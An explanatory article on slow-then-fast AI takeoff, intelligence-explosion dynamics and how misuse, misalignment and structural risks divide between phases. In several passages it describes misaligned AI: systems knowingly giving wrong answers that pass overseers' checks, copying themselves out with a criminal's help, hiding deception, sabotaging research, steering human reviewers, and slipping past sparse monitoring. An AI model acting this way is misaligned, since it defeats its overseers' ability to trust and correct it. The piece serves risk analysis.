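# Slow-then-fast AI takeoff and how the risks divide between its two phases

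## Takeoff, phases and kinds of risk

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines, and people who study the risks of AI still disagree about whether such a process would take decades, years or days. Some researchers now expect AI to improve gradually for years, with many companies and countries sharing the gains, and then much faster once AI systems do most AI research.

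If AI progress is gradual and then sudden, the main dangers may change when it speeds up. On this view, while AI is a tool that many people use, the worst harm would come from people who use it to hurt others and from the competition it causes. Once AI systems do AI research themselves, faster than people can follow, the worst harm would come from the systems. Whether this view is right affects how governments and laboratories should divide their effort. People in the field understand several of the terms used in this discussion in conflicting ways, including "slow" and "fast".

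### What "slow" and "fast" measure

Takeoff speed is the time between two stated markers of capability, so moving either marker changes the speed and sometimes whether the takeoff is called slow or fast.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Both points are hard to identify, since an AI system can outdo every person at some tasks while failing at others that most people find simple.

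Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed in 2018 that needs only economic statistics. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to finish first because any year in which output doubles also falls inside some four-year stretch in which it doubles, which would make the test trivial. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at the recent rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever seen. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before powerful ones arrived, and he took his opponents to expect a world that looked much as it did in 2018 until somebody was about to gain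 a decisive advantage.

Economic output can lag far behind AI capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a case in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while businesses adopt it slowly. Outsiders would see little of this progress until developers released something, and a company could build systems far beyond human ability in a year when world output grew at its usual pace.

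Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured capability directly in a 2023 report. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, counting each task by its economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Could" means that the system is good enough, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Davidson expected use to lag: about three years for the change in capability, but perhaps ten for businesses to go from using AI in a fifth of economic tasks to using it in nearly all of them, provided the systems did as people intended. He gave these probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

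| Takeoff takes less than | Clock runs on tasks across the economy | Clock runs on tasks in AI research | Economy-wide clock, if full automation needs far less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

The first two columns of figures describe the same expected future and differ only in which tasks start and stop the clock. That alone takes the chance of a takeoff under three years from a half to less than a third. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research ahead of the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the work in AI research, so the economy-wide clock starts when the acceleration is already under way. The last column instead changes an assumption about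 how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do everything.

Davidson warned that these numbers were still changing, and they are best read as a record of his estimates at the time. In his model, investors recognize AI's importance around 2034, a date Scott Alexander already thought far too late when he reviewed the report in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

Forecasters have since begun to measure takeoff using milestones closer to AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates this would take 1.5 years if a laboratory goes at full speed, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes to mean the laboratory's usual allocation of computing power and no regulation. Most people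 would call that fast, but it is moderate by Bostrom's durations.

"Slow" is also misleading because many writers have used it to mean smooth, as opposed to a takeoff that begins with one sudden breakthrough, and smooth progress can be fast. Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher than the next but the slope is very steep. He added that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense the faster of the two, because early AI systems already speed up research a little, while on the other path AI contributes nothing until the breakthrough. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, by the forum writer Raemon, made the same complaint and preferred "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon held only weakly that smooth takeoffs would on average take less calendar time. Even so, someone who hears "slow" and concludes that there is plenty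 of time may be wrong, since a "slow" takeoff may leave less time than a sudden one.

### The two phases

"Slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" can describe different stretches of one timeline, which resolves part of the disagreement between their proponents. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a forum thread, replying to someone who thought a fast takeoff unrealistic and expected a gradual rise over a decade or two. Nesov remarked that "slow takeoff" seems to be mostly about the time before AI systems can do research, and "fast takeoff" about what happens after. He found a timeline with both coherent, although people present the two as rivals. He expected the later stretch to be fast because AI systems that can do research at all would do it orders of magnitude faster than people. The other commenter agreed that history would speed up, but doubted that there would be any single moment at which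 AI became superintelligent. Nesov's remark shows that the two kinds of takeoff are compatible, but it isn't evidence that events will go this way.

Progress can also be both gradual and sudden, depending on what it is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the assumptions behind safety planning at Google DeepMind, assumes that general capabilities will not make a large jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. It does not assume that progress will be gradual over time. If AI systems supply the research effort, that input could grow enormously within months, and capability would then rise smoothly relative to effort but almost vertically over time. Developers could still test their safety methods on each generation of systems before the next, but they would have very little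 time for each test.

The first phase is the gradual period, in which people still do or direct most AI research and several developers stay close together. The second phase begins only when AI systems do most AI research and progress has also sped up sharply. If AI systems did nearly all the research but progress continued at its old pace, perhaps because experiments still had to wait for scarce chips, the world would still be in the first phase. The shift to the second phase is plausible only because better AI could do better research on AI, a feedback loop that might speed up progress.

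Gradual progress does not guarantee that AI developers stay close together, since one company could pull far ahead of the others without any explosion in progress. The usual picture of first-phase danger depends on developers being close together, because it assumes that many people have access to strong AI and that developers feel pressure from their rivals.

The sharp speed-up is called an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the term for a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They contrast this with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years, so the first phase is slow only by comparison. In September 2026 they judged that the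 productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. On that judgement the world is still in the first phase, possibly late in it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when the second phase begins, because much of the data that would show it is internal to the AI companies.

### Four kinds of risk

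Discussions of AI risk used to sort harms into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division focuses attention on the last step before a harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They added a "structural perspective", an idea that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* credits to their article. They illustrated it with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables helped to cause the war by forcing governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although the trains ran as intended and nobody abused them.

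Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four kinds by where any bad intent lies, because defending against a hostile person is different from defending against a hostile machine.

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm, such as a hacker using an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human overseers' checks even though it has information that they are wrong. They classify harm as misalignment when the system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover biases instilled by training as well as outright deception.

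An accident is harm that neither a person nor the AI system intended, caused by error or misconfiguration. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line and cause a blackout because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, competition or institutions, with no single person or system at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how better sensors and data analysis could let one nuclear power track another's submarines and missiles. The tracked state would fear losing its ability to retaliate and come under pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if its leaders had purely defensive aims and no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if it would have been much the same had one party behaved differently.

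Loss of control is an outcome, so it does not belong on this list. It is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Misalignment is the most direct route to it, but competition could also lead to it by pushing developers to hand over decisions to AI systems that they would rather make themselves.

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "accident" for any harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which includes most of what researchers now call misalignment. An earlier writer who expected the gravest dangers of advanced AI to be accidents may therefore agree with a more recent one who expects them to come from misalignment.

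Real cases rarely involve only one kind of risk. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the system had detected the victim in time for emergency braking, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles, so what looked like an accident had a structural cause. Shah and colleagues describe a different mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers.

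Negligence is the hardest case to classify. In the discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that perhaps most of the existential risk lies in negligent but unintended events, somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, answered that calling a product failure an "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He would reserve "structural" for problems in which no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Under the counterfactual test, a laboratory that skips safety tests out of carelessness has made its own mistake, but if any laboratory in its position would have to skip them, the problem is structural.

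### The division as a hypothesis

The two-phase division is the claim that misuse and structural harm dominate the first phase and misalignment dominates the second. It has no standard statement, but various researchers argue for parts of it, mostly based on who holds power over AI before and after takeoff speeds up. Accidents dominate neither phase. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from accidents much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering already works well against honest mistakes.

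The claim can't be tested until "dominate" is defined, because two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how the risks divide. Suppose that in one year criminals commit thousands of frauds with AI, and there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that an AI system permanently escapes human control. Misuse dominates by number of incidents, but misalignment may well dominate by expected harm. Incident records can't settle the second comparison, because the large harm has not happened.

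The hypothesis would be wrong if misaligned systems did serious damage while people still directed the research. It would also be wrong if misuse and structural harm grew as fast as misalignment after the turn, which Chan and colleagues give a reason to take seriously. They warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, lead rivals to strike first for fear of this, and let people with secret access to frontier systems use it against existing institutions. These are misuse and structural harms, and they would arrive in the second phase. If the turn never comes, there is only one phase, so the risks can't be divided between two.

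It can also be hard to assign a harm to one phase, because its cause and the damage may fall in different phases. For example, a developer could train a flaw into a system in the first phase and pass it on to successors that do damage only in the second.

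## How gradual progress could turn into a rapid jump

While people still do an essential part of AI research, they limit its pace, and automating the rest speeds it up only modestly. Once AI systems can do nearly all of it, each improvement to those systems enlarges the workforce that makes the next improvement. Progress would then accelerate if the workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. Researchers have only rough estimates of both rates, so they are more confident about how a jump would happen than about whether it will.

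### Why partial automation looks gradual

Suppose AI systems do a share s of research work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1−s) days, so research speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1−s). Automating 50 percent of the work makes research at most 2 times as fast, automating 90 percent at most 10 times, and automating 99 percent at most 100 times.

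Most of the gain therefore comes at the end. If AI systems took over another tenth of the work each year, research would run at most 1.4 times as fast after three years and 3.3 times as fast after seven. The limit would reach tenfold after nine years and disappear in the tenth. Actual gains would be smaller, since AI systems also take time to do their share. If they did 80 percent of the work five times as fast as people, research would run 2.8 times as fast, against a limit of five. That share is of all research work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, so a company whose AI systems write most of its code may still be far from automating most of its research.

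The limit of 1/(1−s) assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a model of an AI developer with a fixed number of people and chips. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, the limit becomes (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ lies between 0, for no substitution, and 1. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, automating half the work allows nearly a sixfold speed-up, and automating 90 percent allows more than 350-fold. But research gets near these limits only if AI labour is abundant. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, a developer with a fixed number of chips spreads its AI labour more thinly, so it also needs each chip to do more research.

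### The loop after full automation

Full automation would greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On research tasks of up to eight hours, AI models used about half a million tokens per attempt. If that amounts to one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

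Those extra researchers would give progress a one-time boost. The boost could then compound, because better software lets the same chips run more researchers. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave the example of one AI researcher that writes three papers in three months. The papers double the efficiency of its own software, so two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows.

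Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the loop as an equation. He starts from one that the economist Charles Jones used for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given number of chips can supply, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. λ measures how much extra researchers add. At 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 they duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A grows. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. When AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is the number of chips, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes:

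dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

For example, suppose that software efficiency is tripling each year when full automation arrives, which is a continuous growth rate g of 1.10, and that λ−β is 0.3. After t years the growth rate is g / (1 − 0.3 · g · t). It doubles after 18 months, reaches five times its starting value after 29 months and ten times after 33 months, so the doubling from fivefold to tenfold takes only about four months. If λ−β is −0.1 instead, growth slows, and after five years efficiency is only doubling each year.

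Neither case includes the one-time boost from adding millions of AI researchers, so even the slowing case could begin with a burst of progress. Davidson warned in his talk that diminishing returns might shorten a period of tenfold progress without preventing it.

Chan and colleagues express the same condition in terms of the "returns to research effort", which they define as r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Ord uses r instead for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The two quantities usually differ, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, and they are equal when β is 1.

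The loop could run on software alone. AI also helps to design better chips, but factories take years to build, whereas a company can use better software for research almost at once. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes two views. People who think the software loop matters most expect steady progress and then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who put more weight on chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

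### Estimates of the returns

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of papers published, as a measure of research effort, with gains in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and the only one whose 90 percent interval (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

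Ho and Whitfill doubt their own numbers, partly because counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort on language models by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power. On their central figures, these inputs grew at about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at about 1.1, which gives an r of about 0.96. The two measures put language models on opposite sides of the threshold. Economists developed Jones's equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

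Averaging the estimates based on papers, Chan and colleagues take λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01, and calculate that progress would reach ten times its present pace in about 17 months. This is sooner than in the example above, mostly because they start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, or growing more than sixfold a year. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same λ and β would give a tenfold pace after about two years. The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord, like Jones, assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way.

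The true r could also be lower because computing power grew quickly over the period the estimates cover. Some software advances help mainly at large scale, so part of the progress credited to research may have come from having more chips. But r could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also assume that a more capable system is worth only as much as a larger number of ordinary ones, though no number of mediocre researchers may be enough to replace an excellent one.

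Tadepalli deals with this last problem by separating efficiency, the amount of research each chip can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the model, progress accelerates without limit, or explodes, only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return on capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them, so a shortage of AI labour would limit progress more often than a shortage of tasks AI can do. The model ignores possible shortages of chips for experiments or training, and these could only make an explosion less likely.

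In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never does every research task. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the loop would have to be to cause an explosion before full automation. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and take r to be about 1. Since multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the score, they calculate that each point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure is rising.

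### Frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The estimates of r account for diminishing returns, but most leave out the other three.

Computing power could limit a software explosion, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the number of chips would hardly change during one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. If they can't, adding researchers eventually stops helping, and an explosion happens only if a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused one. Their data support either answer. Researchers and chips look like good substitutes in one version of their model,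 but in a version where experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, neither is much use without the other. It is unknown whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could learn to do it better.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input at a leading laboratory. If the number of chips stays fixed and researchers can only partly replace them, r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates of r below 1.

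A shortage of chips might still allow a large jump before it stopped further acceleration. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which a lower value of the parameter ρ means that researchers and chips are harder to substitute for each other. When ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. When ρ is −1, and the two inputs have equal weight, progress would only double in speed. Depending on ρ, a compute bottleneck could thus allow a larger jump than the tenfold one in the example, or hardly any jump.

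The supply of internet text is likely to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where AI models can learn by attempting problems and checking whether they succeeded. AI research suits this method because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less well because feedback often requires slow and costly laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at making AI more efficient, from a broad one that also raises economic output.

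Tasks that are hard to automate could also end an acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and the gains would stop until AI could improve the other process too. From outside, such a spurt might at first look like an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation that spreads fast enough gets past such obstacles, but they found no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will matter.

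Time is the remaining friction, and there is no direct evidence on how much it matters. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however many AI researchers are waiting to use it. Davidson suggested that developers might accept shorter runs. If their software had become 10,000 times as efficient, they could train for one month instead of three and still keep a more than 3,000-fold gain. They could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, adds that more efficient software could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter.

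### The time for one round

Ord objects that the usual equations treat progress as continuous, although it comes in rounds. AI systems design a successor, the developer trains it, and only then can the successor begin work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and says it has received too little attention.

In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite at a definite date if λ is larger than β. In the example above, that would be about three years after full automation. But if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number of them fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the improvements become. A could reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into the time available.

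Ord discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems doing research make computers twice as fast and therefore work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with speed reaching infinity after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed stays finite, but after three years and nine months the process settles at four doublings a year, eight times the starting rate. Speed then multiplies by 16 every year.

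A tenfold pace would also be hard to reach because each round takes time. In the loop example, software efficiency would then double about every 23 days. If each round still took three months, it would have to make the software about 16 times as efficient, compared with 1.3 times at the start. Developers would need either much bigger gains from each round or much shorter rounds.

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. They now range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for training a model, to seconds for changing the software tools around it, but he thinks the fastest of these processes would soon run out of improvements to make. He sketches an explosion in which growth starts at a human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the generations, continues at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. He therefore considers an endless explosion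 much less likely, but still thinks it quite possible that growth will speed up for a time.

### How a fixed lag becomes a large gap

While progress is gradual, being a few months behind puts a developer at little disadvantage. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's level four months later. At today's pace, the rival is missing four months of progress. Once the leader has worked at ten times that pace for four months, the rival is still four months behind, but it is missing what would be 40 months of progress at today's pace.

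If software efficiency triples each year at today's pace, the leader's advantage grows from about 1.4-fold to about 39-fold. With the same number of chips, the leader could then run about 39 times as much AI labour as the rival. The gap would also widen before the pace reached tenfold. In the earlier example, where the rival follows the same path four months later, it is already 27 months of today's progress behind when the leader first reaches a tenfold pace.

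These figures count only software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional computing power. If software progress became ten times as fast while computing power kept growing as it does now, total progress would be about 5.5 times as fast, and a four-month lag would equal about 22 months of progress at today's pace.

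The lag might not stay at four months. Followers could shorten it by using their own AI systems to reproduce the leader's methods faster. But they now learn partly from the products leaders release, so the lag would grow if a leader kept its best systems in-house because they were most valuable for research. Ord thinks the widening gap makes it more likely that one developer takes everything. Access to strong AI could then stop being widely shared even if nobody meant to exclude anyone.

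If progress then levelled off, as Ord expects, the rival would reach the same ceiling four months after the leader. But during those four months, nobody else would have systems to match the leader's.

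## The view that misuse comes first and misalignment later

Some people expect the dangers of AI to follow the order of the two phases, with misuse before misalignment. In written testimony to the US Senate, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and factual errors were already present or soon would be. He thought that in two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, particularly in biology. He considered the threat to humanity from autonomous models themselves a long-term risk.

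The four arguments for this order concern how capable a system must be to do serious harm, how many people can use it, how closely people check its work, and which kind of research AI systems take over first. The people who make these arguments usually accept only part of the two-phase division.

### The capability that serious harm requires

Someone who already intends harm needs AI only for the steps they can't do alone. An AI system that tried to take over would have to do every step while companies and governments tried to stop it. Misuse should therefore become dangerous at a lower level of capability than misalignment.

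Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives rough estimates of the risk from misalignment at a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. It expresses the risk as an equivalent chance of AI takeover. The guesses are 0.25 percent for systems that make AI research three times as fast, 5 percent for a tenfold speed-up, and 25 percent for systems just able to automate AI research completely. The post describes these numbers as very uncertain. One reason the risk rises so steeply is that a system has to out-compete people to take over, so it would need to be very capable even if the company were reckless and the system could escape easily.

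The same author expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before it becomes very dangerous, at least if developers can no longer read a model's reasoning. A company might then have a deceptive system for some time while it is too weak to do much damage. Misalignment could therefore begin in the first phase even if, as the two-phase division holds, it does its harm in the second.

The argument from capability is also uneven, because it compares any serious misuse with a complete takeover. An AI agent that can carry out a cyberattack on a criminal's orders could carry out the same attack without orders. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that misusing an AI agent will basically mean telling it to do something autonomously. What happens next will look much the same as if the agent had acted on its own aims. Misuse requires less capability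 only while people do an essential part of the work. Once agents can do all of it, misuse is easier mainly because a criminal can supply the harmful aim, whereas a misaligned system must have acquired one in training and must hide it from its developer.

How much earlier misuse becomes dangerous also depends on how severe the harm is. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, makes the most direct case that deliberate harm comes first. One reader objected that misuse could keep humanity from ever facing the problem of controlling AI only if it caused an existential catastrophe, which seemed unlikely from systems short of superintelligence. Another commenter suggested that somebody might tell each new AI release to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. Such instructions would become dangerous somewhat earlier than innocent ones, but a further reply argued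 that the two dangers would arrive extremely close together. Misuse may therefore lead to fraud or a single attack years before misalignment becomes dangerous, but threaten human extinction almost no earlier than misalignment does.

### How many people can use it

While progress is gradual, strong AI spreads quickly from the lab that built it to everyone else. The forum post gives image generators as an example. DALL-E's developer blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, and when Stable Diffusion, a similar system without those limits, came out, such pictures were among the first things people made with it. The post predicts the same for a "very capable but not-quite-superhuman" general system, as long as takeoff is not explosive.

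The number of users matters because very few people want to do extreme harm. Suppose one person in ten million would try to commit mass murder if they had the means. A system with 500 million users would reach about 50 such people, while one limited to a company's 5,000 employees would probably reach none.

Wide access also helps defenders, but how much depends on the kind of attack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up both cyberattacks and the defences against them, since both are mostly digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The argument from access is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

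The view that misuse comes first and misalignment later is weaker as a claim about the fast phase than about the slow one. If a leading developer kept its best systems to itself, fewer people could misuse them, but each of those people could do far more, so the total risk from misuse could fall or rise.

The forum post also gives little support to the idea that misalignment is the later risk. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, had estimated a 15 percent chance that loss of control over AI would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future, if people developed human-level AI by 2070. The post replied that this figure assumes humanity survives deliberate misuse of earlier systems, and put the chance without that assumption well below 5 percent. One reason was that preventing misuse would require most of the work needed to prevent misalignment. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a safe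 system must both lack harmful aims of its own and take orders only from people with good intentions. Filtering out malicious users does not remove harmful aims that a system acquired in training.

### How closely people check the work

A developer can catch a misaligned system if people understand and check what it does, but they do less of this as AI systems take over research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe AI agents taking over first the execution of research, such as writing code, then the review of other agents' work, and finally decisions about what to study and what to release. They judge that companies have nearly finished handing over execution and are quickly handing over review, though people still make the large decisions.

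People already check only a tiny share of AI agents' work directly. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see between one in two million and one in a million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of coding agents' work go to people for review.

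These fractions alone don't show that oversight is bad, because the monitors cover most of the activity and much of it may be too trivial to need a person. But the companies have not published tests of how well their human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. People may also be slow to deal with a sudden rise in flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Even a person's approval can mean little. In one trial they cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time.

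People may also become less able to check AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The paper argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece of it is too hard for experts to understand. It proposes that independent auditors ask researchers to explain selected work without help from AI, and that the work stop until they can. Such audits could let a developer keep more oversight than it otherwise would, though with some loss of speed.

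Losing oversight raises the risk from misalignment more than the risk from ordinary misuse, because a developer's staff are the people best placed to notice a system sabotaging research or passing its faults to a successor. The timing fits the two-phase division less well, because oversight weakens as companies delegate more work, and they can delegate most of it before progress speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues say the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin now. On their account, misalignment becomes a serious concern late in the first phase, and a sharp acceleration would then leave people even less time to notice a problem and stop it.

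### Which research AI systems take over first

The last argument is that AI may learn to make systems more capable before it learns to make them safe. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research early, partly because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

Safety research has fewer clear measures of success than capability research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, such as judging what a paper's results imply, where they can't. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capability research because nobody can safely find out whether a powerful system is aligned by deploying it and watching what it does. Researchers have to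 rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the real system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes ordinary AI research as showing what a system can do, and alignment research as showing what nobody can make it do. A score of 99.9 percent is excellent for the first purpose, but the remaining 0.1 percent matters most for the second.

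Fuzzy tasks also make it hard to add up evidence. Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. If they can fail only because of the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make this problem worse, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Training models to win human approval would also leave mostly the errors that human reviewers tend to miss. A developer could then be confident that a misaligned system was safe even if none of the AIs doing the research had tried to deceive anyone. Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in alignment a developer might discover the error only after deploying the system.

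Some evidence suggests that AI can already do the measurable part of safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and uses 28 people experienced in AI safety as a human comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a separate case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did. But these results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. The study of the ten failures also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

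The important difference is therefore between research that people can score and research that they can't, which only partly matches the split between capability and safety. Deciding which line of capability research to pursue is also hard to score, and people still set the higher-level directions. Safety would fall furthest behind if AI systems could run nearly all experiments but could not judge what the results meant.

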